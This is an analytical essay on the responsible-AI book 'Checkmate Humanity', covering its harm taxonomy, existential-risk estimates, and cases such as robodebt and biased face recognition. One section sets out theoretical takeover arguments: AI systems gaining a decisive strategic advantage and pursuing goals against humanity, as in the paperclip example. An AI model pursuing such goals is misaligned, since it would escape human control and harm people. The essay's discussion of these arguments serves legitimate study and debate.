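# "Checkmate Humanity: The How and Why of Responsible AI" by Catriona Wallace and co-authors

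## The book, its authors and its reception

*Checkmate Humanity: The How and Why of Responsible AI* is a 2022 Australian book about the harms that artificial intelligence (AI) can do and how organisations and governments can reduce them. Its lead author, the technology entrepreneur Catriona Wallace, wrote it with Sam Kirshner and Richard Vidgen, two academics at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney, and three other contributors. *Checkmate Humanity* maps the damage "from individual harms right through to full existential risk" (the risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential).

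The urgency comes from the claim that developers are building AI faster and faster while preparation for its risks falls behind. To support the first half of that claim, the book's sales description puts the AI sector at US$59.67 billion in 2021, growing at 39.4 percent a year to US$422.37 billion by 2028. However, growth from the first figure to the second over seven years would be about 32 percent a year. In *The Business of AI*, a UNSW BusinessThink podcast interview given while the authors were still writing the book, Wallace valued the sector in 2021 at US$327 billion, more than five times as much. Presumably the two estimates count different things as AI. The sector is clearly growing, but the figures are much less certain than their decimal places suggest.

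Wallace also said that she and her co-authors had sorted people's everyday contacts with AI into 18 categories. They estimated that an average middle-aged person encounters AI about 28 times a day and a teenager more than a hundred times. She did not explain how they counted.

The evidence that preparation was lagging was weaker. Wallace pointed out that Australia had guidelines for AI but no hard rules, and that its AI funding was about $2 per person, compared with $20 in the United States. But a country could spend heavily on AI without being any readier for its risks.

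### What the authors mean by AI and responsible AI

Wallace defined AI in the interview as "any software that can mimic or replicate human intelligence". Wallace acknowledged that this definition is very broad and listed AI's components as data, algorithms (the procedures a computer follows), and the capacity to analyse, decide and automate. Machine learning, the core of most current systems, is software that learns without a person reprogramming it.

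Wallace added that such software gets smarter with every task, but many systems learn from data before anyone uses them and then stay fixed until the developer retrains them. The difference matters for responsibility because an organisation can test a fixed model before release, but has to monitor a changing model for as long as it runs.

In the same episode, Kirshner described AI more narrowly, as "a superior method for predictions" that takes in data and makes a best guess. Kirshner said almost everything a business does can become a prediction problem. This description is less vivid than Wallace's but probably more useful for the book's purposes, because it separates the guess from what people then do with it.

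Wallace explained responsible AI mostly by its purpose, which is to help organisations avoid unintended harms. Its components include ethical AI and accountability, which means that if a system does damage, both the organisation that used it and the vendor that supplied it should answer for that damage. Responsible AI applies to designing, buying and running AI systems.

The word "unintended" makes the definition narrower than *Checkmate Humanity*, which also covers intentional harm, according to the publisher's description. In the interview, Wallace listed bad actors using AI in warfare or to manipulate elections among the dangers, and a company's internal controls can do little to stop them.

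Wallace reduced the idea to questions that managers can ask without knowing anything about the software. Does the organisation have an AI strategy? Does that strategy have a responsible AI framework? Do the people running the strategy understand ethical AI, from governance down to the code?

### The "entanglement" of organisations and AI

Those questions rest on the book's main premise. According to the publisher's description, AI "is a technology and by itself can do nothing", and it gains agency only when an organisation adopts it as part of its business and decision-making. Kirshner and colleagues say they study an "entanglement" of organisations and AI, and they do not want to focus on either one alone.

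When a lender uses a model to score loan applicants, whether a bad score hurts someone depends on the cut-off the lender picks, whether an employee may overrule it, and whether the applicant has anywhere to complain. A more accurate model or a new manager might therefore leave much of the harm in place.

According to the description, these decisions become more numerous and consequential as organisations scale up their systems, and people often do not know that AI is involved, which makes harm difficult to recognise and even harder to correct.

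Wallace and Kirshner both offered practical observations that fit this picture. Kirshner cited a McKinsey partner in Sydney who said that a firm cannot just plug AI into an existing process and has to rethink the business around it. Wallace reported that senior managers often push responsibility for ethics down to engineers, who think those managers have no real idea what it involves and who are also under pressure to finish code and ship products. In Wallace's experience, boards tend to know least. If the entanglement causes harm, an engineer who cleans up the data can fix only part of it, so Wallace wanted training for directors as well as data scientists. These observations come from consulting experience with clients, though, and are weak evidence of how common the pattern is.

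The premise is harder to apply to the most extreme cases the book covers. In the same interview Wallace described machines that learn on their own, make their own decisions and eventually have no need for "their human masters". Such a machine does not seem to need an organisation to give it agency. One could reply that some organisation still had to build it and switch it on, and I think that is right about where the danger starts.

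That reply explains where the danger starts, but it does less to show that the controls a lender needs would also restrain an AI system with its own goals.

### The authors

Wallace has a doctorate in organisational behaviour but comes more from business than from academia. The doctoral thesis, titled "Technology Substituting for Leadership" in UN Global Compact Network Australia's *Dr Catriona Wallace*, was already about what happens to managers when machines take over part of their work. Wallace co-founded the market research firm ACA Research and the design firm Fifth Quadrant, then founded Flamingo AI, which built virtual assistants for financial companies and listed on the Australian stock exchange in 2016. By 2021 Wallace was running Ethical AI Advisory, a consultancy that trained boards and executives, and chairing Boab AI, a venture capital fund for AI companies. Wallace also helped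 a federal minister's office put together the AI Ethics Principles, eight voluntary principles that the Australian government published in November 2019.

This background gives Wallace a close view of how companies buy and use AI, and the book recommends a kind of service she was selling. The advice may still be right, but her financial interest is a reason to look for support from people without such an interest.

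Kirshner is an associate professor of business analytics at UNSW who studies when people listen to AI. Kirshner explained in the podcast that consumers happily take a weather forecast from a machine but prefer a human doctor's diagnosis, even where the AI's is often better. They also prefer human judgement about dating, because they consider their needs unique, but are much more willing to let an algorithm pick investments. Vidgen, the other main co-author, is a UNSW professor in the same field.

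Of the three contributors, Tiberio Caetano works at the Gradient Institute, an Australian nonprofit that researches responsible AI, Kimberlee Weatherall is a law professor, and Rumtin Sepasspour works on policy for existential risks. Their specialities match the chapters on automated decisions, regulation and existential risk, but the published outline has no bylines, so who wrote which chapter is a guess. Wallace was also a director of the Gradient Institute, and Ethical AI Advisory became part of it, according to a speaker profile from SXSW Sydney.

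The publisher's description gives nine contributors, but the listings name only six. *Case Study*, an account by The Book Adviser, the firm that helped produce the book, also gives six: Wallace, two main co-authors and three contributors. Including the two foreword writers makes eight, and no available source explains the ninth.

### From "SurvivAI" to publication

The book was originally called "SurvivAI". Wallace told the UNSW podcast that she was writing it with Kirshner and Vidgen, in an episode listed as 5 October 2021 (The Business Of, 2021). The title had changed by July 2022, when Foyster (2022), in *Dr Catriona Wallace On The Importance Of Embracing AI and Digital Change*, quoted Wallace as saying that *Checkmate Humanity* would launch on 16 August. A profile by Respect Zone also lists an August 2022 release, so the 2023 date sometimes given for the book is wrong. Global Stories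 published the book.

The Book Adviser drew up the style guide, managed the references, found a designer, proofreader and printer, and developed a marketing plan around the launch. The book launched about three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and so before chatbots became an everyday tool for much of the public.

### The chapters in order

The outline runs from how the technology works to what the law should do about it:

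- The forewords, by Louis Rosenberg and Ed Santow, come with the warning that preparation is not keeping up with development.
- "AI in context", the introduction, presents harm as a matter of organisations and AI together.
- "How AI works" is a primer on algorithms, machine learning and deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered networks.
- "AI benefits and harms" asks why AI goes wrong and contains the taxonomy, a classification of harms that the authors call the world's first.
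- "The metaverse - the next ethical battlefield" is about the risks of shared virtual worlds and how to limit them.
- "Existential risks of AI" opens with Stephen Hawking's remark that powerful AI will be either the best or the worst thing to happen to humanity.
- "AI development and deployment" takes the organisation's side, with a model of how firms develop AI and embed it in their processes.
- "Derisking automated decisions" starts from the idea that human and automated decision-making fail in different ways and need different governance, a subject on which the Gradient Institute has also published a report.
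- "The Responsible AI index" introduces a repeated survey that scores Australian organisations on their practices.
- "Regulation and governance of AI" covers rules to limit, mitigate and remedy the harms.

The metaverse chapter is more dated than the rest of the book. Wallace had just launched the Responsible Metaverse Alliance, which promotes safe virtual worlds, when she told Foyster in July 2022 that a metaverse sequel was already under consideration.

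### Reception

Nearly all the published praise comes from people with some connection to the book or its authors. Rosenberg, who runs Unanimous AI, developed an early augmented reality system as a researcher, according to VentureBeat's *Louis Rosenberg, Unanimous A.I*. He warns that AI systems are learning to master "the game of humans" and that industry lacks urgency about safeguards. Rosenberg (2023) took up the same theme in *AI systems are being taught to 'master the game of humans'*, where he predicted that AI would probably be super-intelligent and sentient by 2040. His support shows that the book appeals to someone who already shared the concerns it raises.

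Santow was Australia's Human Rights Commissioner from 2016 to 2021, according to the author note to Santow and Nellor (2024), and is now a professor of responsible technology. In the foreword, he commends the book's "firm foundation of scientific fact". His praise carries some weight because he knows the legal side of the subject well. But authors choose who writes their forewords, and Wallace had praised Santow's work on algorithmic decisions in the podcast a year earlier.

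The Smith School of Business at Queen's, Kirshner's old university in Canada, ran a short alumni notice titled *Sam Kirshner*. It is positive about the book's "practical solutions for leaders" but does not test any of them.

In the longest review, *Checkmate Humanity*, published in March 2026, kelsey (2026) finds that the book is serious and accessible, neither promotes AI uncritically nor predicts doom, and is more coherent than one would expect from such a large team. The reviewer does not take a position on whether the taxonomy is the world's first but considers it useful for giving readers a vocabulary. One of the reader comments calls the book a "one-stop-shop bible for AI". The review is very weak evidence of the book's quality. It appeared on the website of The Book Adviser, which helped produce the book and sells it for $39.95, and it discusses no particular case or recommendation.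 The words "Amazon", "Issuu" and "LinkedIn" also appear out of place at the ends of sentences, which suggests that much of the review came from publicity pages.

Nobody without a stake in the book appears to have reviewed it or examined its argument in print. No AI preprint that cites it has come to light either, but that is a weaker sign of neglect, since the book addresses managers and policymakers, who seldom write preprints.

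## The argument from everyday harms to human extinction

### The taxonomy and what it covers

The public descriptions of *Checkmate Humanity* name the lowest and highest categories in its taxonomy, harm to one person and existential risk, but not the categories in between. Kirshner and colleagues also mention risks to society, humanity and the planet, which suggests at least a few levels above harm to an individual.

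Wallace did not sort her examples from the UNSW podcast into the taxonomy's categories, so the following is only a guess at where they fit. A woman who gets a tenth of her husband's credit limit suffers an individual harm, which becomes a group harm when the same model does this to other women. Manipulating an election would harm a whole society, and machines that pursue their own goals against human interests would belong at the far end of the taxonomy.

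The same chapter covers the claim that poor visibility and accountability keep AI harms hidden. This is plausible. A rejected loan applicant sees only their own refusal, and detecting a pattern of unfair refusals takes thousands of applications, which usually only the lender has. The extent of hidden harm is hard to measure, because any count of AI harms leaves out the ones nobody noticed. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, for example, relies on a database of incidents that members of the public and experts report voluntarily, and the Initiative warns that this biases the sample.

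Experts give some support to the accountability half of the claim. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a June 2026 MIT study of 272 specialists. They judged AI users and the public to be the most vulnerable, but assigned the main responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and similar bodies. The study warns of an "accountability sink", in which so many parties share responsibility that nobody really has it.

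Job loss does not appear in the chapter outline. Wallace came closest to it in the podcast when she cited analysts who expected AI to handle at least 35 percent of customer interactions within two years. She presented this mostly as an advantage, since virtual assistants work around the clock, never take sick leave and "won't complain". She did not discuss what would happen to the people who currently answer the phones. If the book also leaves them out, that is a serious omission from such a broad classification.

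Kirshner and colleagues name no particular risk in their outline of the metaverse chapter. A virtual world is a place where harm can happen rather than a kind of harm, so the chapter probably covers several categories in the taxonomy.

### Was it the world's first?

As it stands, the claim that this is the "world's first taxonomy of AI harms" is false. In 2021 the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha had already divided AI harms into individual, collective and societal ones, as Khazanah Research Institute's *visualising societal harms of artificial intelligence* explains. Collective harm is the sum of the harms to individuals who share a characteristic such as skin colour. Societal harm goes beyond that sum, as when AI damages the democratic process or worsens inequality. Smuha objected that the law concentrates on individuals and relies on them to seek damages. This problem is worse if, as Wallace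 and her co-authors believe, people often cannot tell that AI has harmed them.

In 2019, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe published another classification, which divided AI risks into accidents, misuse and structural risks. Structural risks come from the way AI changes its surroundings, for example by putting pressure on rival armies. Vold and Harris organised their discussion of human extinction around the same division in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (2021).

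A narrower version of the claim could still be true. *Checkmate Humanity* may have been the first work to put a refused loan and human extinction into one classification of harms, since Smuha's levels stop at society and Zwetsloot and Dafoe sort risks by cause. But the book does not limit its claim in this way. *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Rismani, Henne and colleagues, 2023) presents a taxonomy that came out after the book, but it refers to a growing body of research that had already identified a wide range of harms.

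Arranging harms from the individual up to humanity can also obscure how severe they are. Vold and Harris explain that the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures risks by both scope (how many people they affect) and severity (how badly). A scale that counts only scope would rank an app that wastes ten minutes of a billion people's time above a wrong diagnosis that kills one patient.

The MIT tracker avoids this by rating severity separately from the kind of harm. It has 13 kinds of harm, each rated on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Ten come from a taxonomy by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and the Initiative added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know and believe) and child sexual exploitation. A language model reads the reports and assigns the ratings, and the Initiative found that it agrees with experts about as well as two experts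 agree with each other. But the Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains that anyone using CSET's framework first has to choose a definition of AI and the harms to track. With a definition as broad as Wallace's, the count would be very large.

*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) is written for the wider public, whereas *Checkmate Humanity* mainly addresses organisations and governments. The taxonomy's categories started from existing taxonomies and documented incidents, which ties them to things that have already gone wrong. MIT's scale has a similar limit because it rates one incident at a time, so, as the Initiative acknowledges, it misses harms that build up gradually, such as the displacement of workers.

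*Checkmate Humanity* covers more severe harms than either, because it includes human extinction. Extinction has never happened, so the book's argument that it could happen can't depend on past incidents.

### The steps from learning machines to extinction

In the podcast, Wallace's argument went roughly like this:

1. AI systems learn on their own, which makes them hard to understand, explain and control, even for the people who programmed them.
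2. Bad actors may use them for warfare, engineered disease or political manipulation, or the systems may pursue goals that diverge from human values.
3. There are very few binding rules to prevent either.
4. AI is therefore one of the most serious threats to humanity unless people control it.

The first step of the argument rests partly on experience. Data scientists often struggle to explain what their own models have done, and Wallace had seen companies get nervous about having to give such explanations. Her further claim, that machines will eventually have no need for humans, is a forecast. The difficulty of explaining models does not establish it, because a bank that cannot explain its credit model can still switch it off.

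There is more evidence for misuse of AI than for runaway machines, at least on a small scale. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, cites studies in which language models helped with phishing emails and wrote text roughly as persuasive as human writing. Arguing from these harms to extinction requires judgements about how much AI would help someone make a biological weapon and how many people would want to use one. Vold and Harris add that a direct extinction risk must be able to reach everyone. They consider direct extinction from AI even less likely than indirect extinction, where a catastrophe leaves survivors unable to recover.

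The point about regulation was reasonable in 2021 but has dated faster than the others. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* notes. In any case, weak rules only make an existing danger worse, so they aren't evidence that AI is dangerous.

The remaining case is machines with their own goals, and the argument for it is almost entirely theoretical. Vold and Harris set it out premise by premise, which its proponents rarely do. Their first premise is that people could build an AI system with a decisive strategic advantage over every other form of intelligence, including ours. People might be unable to control such a system. According to the "orthogonality thesis", a system's intelligence does not determine its goals, so an uncontrollable system could have goals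 that conflict with human values.

The last premise is the "instrumental convergence thesis", which holds that systems with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate goals. The standard illustration is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which takes over the world to get the materials. Vold and Harris conclude that it is possible to build AI systems that pose an existential threat.

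One suggestion is that a system could get such an advantage through an intelligence explosion, in which an AI system that is better than people at designing AI builds a better version of itself, which builds a better one again. Vold and Harris report several objections. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has speculated that all forms of intelligence run into a "wall of complexity". The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out that each improvement might bring smaller gains than the one before, or that the system might run short of resources. Defenders can answer that these obstacles might be absent, but that only shows that an explosion is possible. The argument as a whole likewise shows only that extinction is possible, so someone could accept every premise and still think the chance of it is tiny.

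The technology has also changed since people developed this argument, which the philosopher Toby Ord made central to the AI section of his 2020 book *The Precipice*. In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said that the classic scenario does not directly apply to language models, because they are not inherently agents (systems that pursue goals). He added that they had been trained on an enormous amount of writing about human values, so the difficulty was now "making them care" about ethics rather than teaching it to them. He also thought that competition among the world's largest companies had made it more tempting to cut corners on safety. Ord expected people to turn language models into powerful agents, and developers have since done so, which makes the theoretical argument less out of date than it might have looked in 2024.

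### The one-in-six figure

Wallace said on the podcast that there was a one in six chance of AI destroying humanity, or coming near to it, by the end of the century, a figure she took from *The Precipice*. She put the chances for nuclear war, climate change, asteroids, pandemics and engineered disease at between one in a thousand and one in a hundred thousand. UNSW BusinessThink's *AI*, an article based on the episode, repeats these figures without correction.

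One in six is Ord's estimate of the total risk from all causes, according to the introduction to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. Ord put the risk from AI at about one in ten over the next hundred years and the risk from engineered pandemics at one in thirty, figures that EA Crux Project's *Toby Ord* also gives. Wallace therefore overstated the AI estimate by two-thirds and understated the one for engineered pandemics by a factor of more than thirty. The second, much larger error is strange because Wallace had said earlier in the interview that bad actors could use AI to engineer disease.

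Wallace and her co-authors were still writing the book when she gave the interview, so the published chapter may well have the right numbers. AI also stays at the top of Ord's list after the correction, which is what Wallace most needed from the list.

Ord warned readers not to treat his estimates as objective or precise, and wrote that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". For AI, that gives a range of about 3 to 30 percent. Wallace's 17 percent is a misquotation, but it falls well within that range.

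*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* questions whether anyone can know even the order of magnitude of such risks. It also points out that Ord never defines exactly what "unaligned AI" includes. His one-in-ten estimate might cover only systems that seize power for themselves, or also systems that obey a malicious owner. If it covers only the first kind, the total risk from AI is higher than his figure.

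An estimate like this is one well-informed person's degree of belief. It can help people rank dangers and find out where they disagree. It can't be used like an accident statistic, because there are no past cases to count, and if AI does kill everyone, nobody will be able to check the forecasts. Even well-qualified people disagree widely. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* summarises a 2022 tournament in which the median expert gave a 6 percent chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, while the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record on short-term predictions, gave 1 percent.

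More recent surveys mostly cover less extreme outcomes. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert expects a 2 percent chance of this by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 10 percent if AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. A disaster of this size could leave more than seven billion people alive, so the 10 percent figure doesn't mean the experts agree with Ord. Their answers also depend heavily on how fast AI improves, which is unknown too.

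According to IDM, the 272 experts in the MIT study judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave at most 1 percent for the same year. Much of the gap probably comes from how the MIT study defined a catastrophe, which included a million deaths but also US$100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Someone could expect several such catastrophes and still consider extinction very unlikely.

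Ord is still worried about AI. In July 2026 he told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that he wanted a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. His median date for AI capable of taking over the world was 2038, but he was so uncertain that he could not rule out its arrival within the next nine months. Wallace did not need the larger number, because a probability well below one in six would still justify a great deal of caution.

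### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Wallace brought up the figure to show that more was at stake than a business or "not getting a credit card". Some ethicists worry about this kind of comparison. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, argue that existential risk makes such good headlines that it draws attention away from people AI is already harming, especially those disadvantaged to begin with. They also see a conflict of interest when technology leaders, who profit from AI, lead the public debate about its ethics.

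The conflict of interest is real, and it applies to some extent to Wallace, who chaired an AI investment fund. But people with an interest in a conclusion can still be right. Jecker and colleagues also direct much of their criticism at longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. A catastrophe within Ord's hundred years could kill people alive today, so one does not have to be a longtermist to worry about it.

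Whether attention has moved away from present harms is a factual question. Jecker and colleagues cite a shift in authorship of AI ethics research from academics towards industry, but that is evidence about who is writing, not about which harms are neglected. They still want people to take existential risk seriously alongside other problems. *Checkmate Humanity* seems to do roughly that. Only one chapter in nine is about existential risk, and after giving the one-in-six figure, Wallace advised managers to check whether their organisation had a framework for ethical AI.

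A more ambitious reply is that present harms and extinction may be a single subject. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes a distinction between "decisive" existential risks, such as a sudden takeover, and "accumulative" ones, which build up. Bales develops a version of the accumulative kind, deliberately assuming that no single actor dominates the world, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI system has unlimited ambitions.

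Bales then makes three claims. AI will cause several distinct harms, including cyberattacks, disinformation, surveillance and unemployment. These harms will interact and do much more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone. The combined damage could be large enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential, for example through a collapse of civilisation that people never recover from.

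The harms could interact. For example, automation could put many people out of work, disinformation could make it harder for voters to agree on a response, and a government that fears unrest could turn to surveillance. The argument's last claim is the most doubtful, because societies have been through terrible combinations of crises and recovered. Bales argues only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate, and leaves out most of the ways AI might help, such as better defence against cyberattacks. This is a sensible way to look for dangers, but it doesn't show how likely they are.

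Still, this account suits *Checkmate Humanity* better than the story about machines with their own goals. It gives a reason to put a refused loan and human extinction in the same taxonomy, and it fits the book's premise that AI does harm through the organisations that use it. It also makes ordinary controls more relevant to the extreme cases, because a lender that checks its model for bias removes a small part of the damage that could build up.

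Job loss is more difficult, because every company can have good reasons to automate and the result can still be mass unemployment. In the MIT study, the experts' estimates for every risk fell once they assumed cost-effective countermeasures, but inequality and unemployment was one of five risks that stayed above 10 percent.

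## Case reports of failed automated decisions and the controls drawn from them

The book's chapter "Derisking automated decisions" probably grew out of *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a report that the Gradient Institute published five months before the book. The titles are nearly identical, and Caetano and Weatherall worked on both. Kirshner and colleagues summarise the chapter in almost the same words that the report uses for its central claim about the different ways people and machines fail. The link is an inference, and the book may depart from the report in places.

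The report covers automated decisions, which are decisions, scores or recommendations that an AI system produces where a person would otherwise have made the judgment. These include systems that only rank job applicants for a recruiter and systems that reject applicants outright.

### How a bank loses control of its lending

Caetano and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of bank lending. Without AI, the board sets the strategy, managers turn it into lending rules, and front-line staff apply the rules to customers, using their discretion where the rules are silent. Risk and compliance staff check that this is done properly, and internal auditors report to the board independently of management.

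If the bank automates the decision, developers run a machine learning algorithm on past customers' records to find which patterns of transactions went with repayment. The resulting model uses a new applicant's transactions to estimate the probability that they will repay. The bank lends according to that probability, for instance to everyone above a cut-off. Developers and a model replace the front-line staff, and nobody at the bank writes the rule that connects a customer's spending to the loan.

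A control gap opens when managers can no longer instruct and delegate effectively. An experienced loan officer knows roughly what "lend responsibly" means, but a developer has to turn it into a quantity that the system can maximise. The manager may know too little about machine learning to give a precise instruction, and the developer too little about lending to notice a bad one. Automated systems also lack a loan officer's discretion. If an applicant accidentally adds a zero to their income, a loan officer will probably query it, but an automated system will accept it unless someone programmed a check.

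A monitoring gap opens when managers and directors can no longer see what is being decided. An auditor can ask a loan officer why an application failed, but an automated system may use a rule that people can't read and may keep no record of why it rejected the application. Complaints also dwindle, because people who might have argued with an employee may see no point in arguing with a computer.

The comparison favours human staff a little. A loan officer can give a respectable reason instead of the real one, and Caetano and colleagues acknowledge that an organisation that never measures its staff's decisions may not know how good they are. A bank can also rerun a model on thousands of old applications, which it can't do with a loan officer. The bank mainly loses the informal supervision that came automatically with having people involved in each decision, and it has to replace that deliberately.

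### Robodebt

Caetano and colleagues sort the failures into three classes. Legitimacy failures happen when an organisation uses its power unlawfully or in ways the public does not accept. Design failures come from turning a reasonable aim into the wrong objective, and execution failures from running the system badly.

The largest case of lost legitimacy in "Checkmate Humanity" is "robodebt", an automated scheme that the Australian government ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover welfare overpayments. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight. The scheme took income figures from the tax office, spread them evenly over the fortnights in the period (income averaging), and compared the result with what the person had reported.

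Suppose someone earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging assigns them $1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so their honest reports of zero income for the last 13 look false.

Officials used to treat such mismatches as leads, and staff gathered more evidence on some of them before deciding that anyone owed money. Under robodebt, the mismatch triggered a letter, and people who did not explain the discrepancy got a debt. The government collected these debts from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

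The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). It promised to cancel the debts and refund the money, and paid a further $112 million to settle a class action. Caetano and colleagues put the settlement at $122 million, which seems to be a mistake. People who objected to the settlement described financial hardship, shame at being called welfare cheats, and in some cases the suicide of a relative.

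In 2021 the court attributed robodebt to incompetence. The judge said ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful. A Royal Commission then made thousands of documents public, and Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, relied on its findings when he approved a new settlement. In late 2014, lawyers inside the Department of Social Services had warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. The 2015 Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and falsely said the government would assess income as before. The government continued the scheme even as a tribunal rejected averaging in numerous cases.

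The National Anti-Corruption Commission later investigated six people and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Information Age reported that one, a general manager in the department that ran the scheme, had misled Social Services officials while the Cabinet submission was being prepared. The other had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) explains that neither case went to prosecutors, because there was not enough admissible evidence.

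The new settlement, which Beach approved in June 2026, is worth up to $548.5 million on top of the original $112 million. Of this, $475 million is compensation, which about 125,000 registered claimants will share, according to SBS. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after a robodebt contributed to the death of someone close to them. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. That roughly equals the two settlements, about $660 million together, plus the $1.763 billion in cancelled debts, so the figure probably includes money that the government was never owed.

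I think robodebt only partly supports the argument about gaps. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who points out that the scheme was "not technically an AI system". Its rule was a simple division that any manager could have understood. Caetano and colleagues, writing before the Royal Commission, suggested that the scheme's designers had mis-specified the problem. In a summary of the work for the Actuaries Institute's *De-Risking Automated Decisions Guidelines for AI Governance*, co-author Chris Dolman calls such risks "unfortunate side-effects" of using AI. This is too kind to robodebt, since some officials had received the warnings.

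Automation still made Robodebt much worse by removing the employees who would have looked for more evidence and applying one bad assumption to hundreds of thousands of people. The case is therefore strong evidence that automation can repeat an unlawful decision on a large scale, though it only weakly supports the claim that managers cannot see what their machines are doing.

### Face recognition

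A lawful system can also lose public acceptance. Caetano and colleagues describe a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested face recognition systems from IBM and Microsoft. The systems were more accurate for men and for white people than for women and people of colour, and least accurate for women of colour. After a public outcry, researchers tested them again in 2019. Both had improved, and the gaps had narrowed but not closed. Amazon's system, which the first study had not covered, performed worse overall and had much larger gaps, though Amazon disputed this.

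The researchers concluded that public pressure had changed the behaviour of the companies they had named. This is plausible, but IBM and Microsoft both responded to the 2018 study by saying they were about to release more accurate versions. If that was true, some of the improvement would have happened anyway. Amazon is also an imperfect comparison, because it may have differed from the other two companies before anyone published anything.

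Searching a whole city's cameras creates a second problem, which equal accuracy would not solve. Police officers who look through footage by hand cannot watch everything, so they start with the places and times where they have reason to expect the suspect, and that reason supports any match they find. An AI system can search the entire network within minutes, without any such reason to support a match.

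A facial recognition system that wrongly matches only one innocent face in 100,000 will still produce about ten false matches when it searches a million faces for one suspect. It will produce at most one correct match, so any particular match is probably wrong. An officer who hears only that the system is "99.999 percent accurate" could easily arrest the wrong person.

IBM stopped offering face recognition in 2020. Amazon then suspended police use of its system for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to the police until a federal law regulated it.

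### Failures of design and execution

A well-intentioned system can still pursue the wrong goal. Caetano and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a grocery marketing system that is set to maximise sales and therefore promotes only unhealthy food, which the manager had neither requested nor ruled out.

In one real case, an algorithm chose patients for a special care programme in the United States. Its designers wanted to predict who would need care, but they lacked detailed health data, so they used the cost of past care as a stand-in. Sicker people tend to cost more, but Black patients had poorer access to health services, so less was spent on their care at the same level of illness. The algorithm therefore passed over Black patients more often than equally sick white patients. The company repeated the researchers' analysis and got the same results, but called their conclusion misleading,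 saying cost was never meant to be the only basis for selecting patients.

In another medical case, people caught the mistake in time. In the mid-1990s, developers built a system to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could decide whom to admit. Data scientists noticed that it rated patients with a history of asthma as lower risk, which made no sense to them. Doctors knew that fewer asthmatic patients died because hospitals admitted them immediately and watched them closely. A hospital that used the predictions to send these patients home would have taken away the care that was keeping them alive.

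This case is the report's best argument for models that people can inspect. Testing the model's accuracy on past patients might not have revealed the problem, because the prediction was correct for patients who got that care.

An automated system can fail in execution even when its aim and design are sound. Caetano and colleagues cite at least two consumer lending cases from Australia's Royal Commission into banking, in which errors in automated systems affected customers for a long time. Either no accountable person noticed the errors, or nobody did enough about them. Caetano and colleagues suggest that managers might have found the same errors sooner if human staff had made them.

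Automated errors also spread faster than one person's mistakes. In January 2016, a faulty Google update reportedly drained the batteries of many Nest thermostats and left their owners without heating. But this was an ordinary software bug, of a kind companies dealt with long before they delegated decisions to AI.

### The recommended controls

*Checkmate Humanity* uses cases that went wrong, which is a sensible way to find out how failures happen but does not show how often they happen. Estimating that would require counting the lending and hospital systems that worked, and knowing how often people made similar mistakes in the same jobs. The book does not claim to provide these figures. It declines to rank the risks and offers its controls as suggestions for organisations to adapt. Most of the cases also end with the failure or the public reaction to it, so they provide little evidence about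 whether the controls would have worked.

The first control is to ask whether to use AI at all. A questionnaire in the report treats three questions as critical:

- Can the organisation measure how well the system meets its goal?
- Can it define the limits on the system's behaviour?
- Can it detect unintended side effects?

Answering the first two narrows the control gap before anyone builds anything, because managers have to specify what they want. Answering the third does the same for the monitoring gap. But the questionnaire doesn't cover whether the decision would be lawful, which mattered most for robodebt, although Caetano and colleagues say a separate legal analysis is necessary. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) now tells officials who commission federal legislation that a system needs express legal authority before it can make administrative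 decisions under an Act.

Next, one person should be accountable for the outcomes. Caetano and colleagues would normally choose the manager who has the power to delegate the decision to the system, and who would once have delegated it to staff. This addresses both gaps, since problems like the lending errors can grow for years if managers and developers each think the other group is responsible. Specialists or a committee can support the manager, but the committee's charter should still state who is accountable.

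Naming a manager achieves little if the bank pays that manager only for profit. Caetano and colleagues therefore want performance targets to include effects on customers, and suggest recording any profit lost to a fairness rule as an "investment in fairness". Such a rule may sometimes cost nothing, because versions of a system that earn about the same profit can treat customers very differently.

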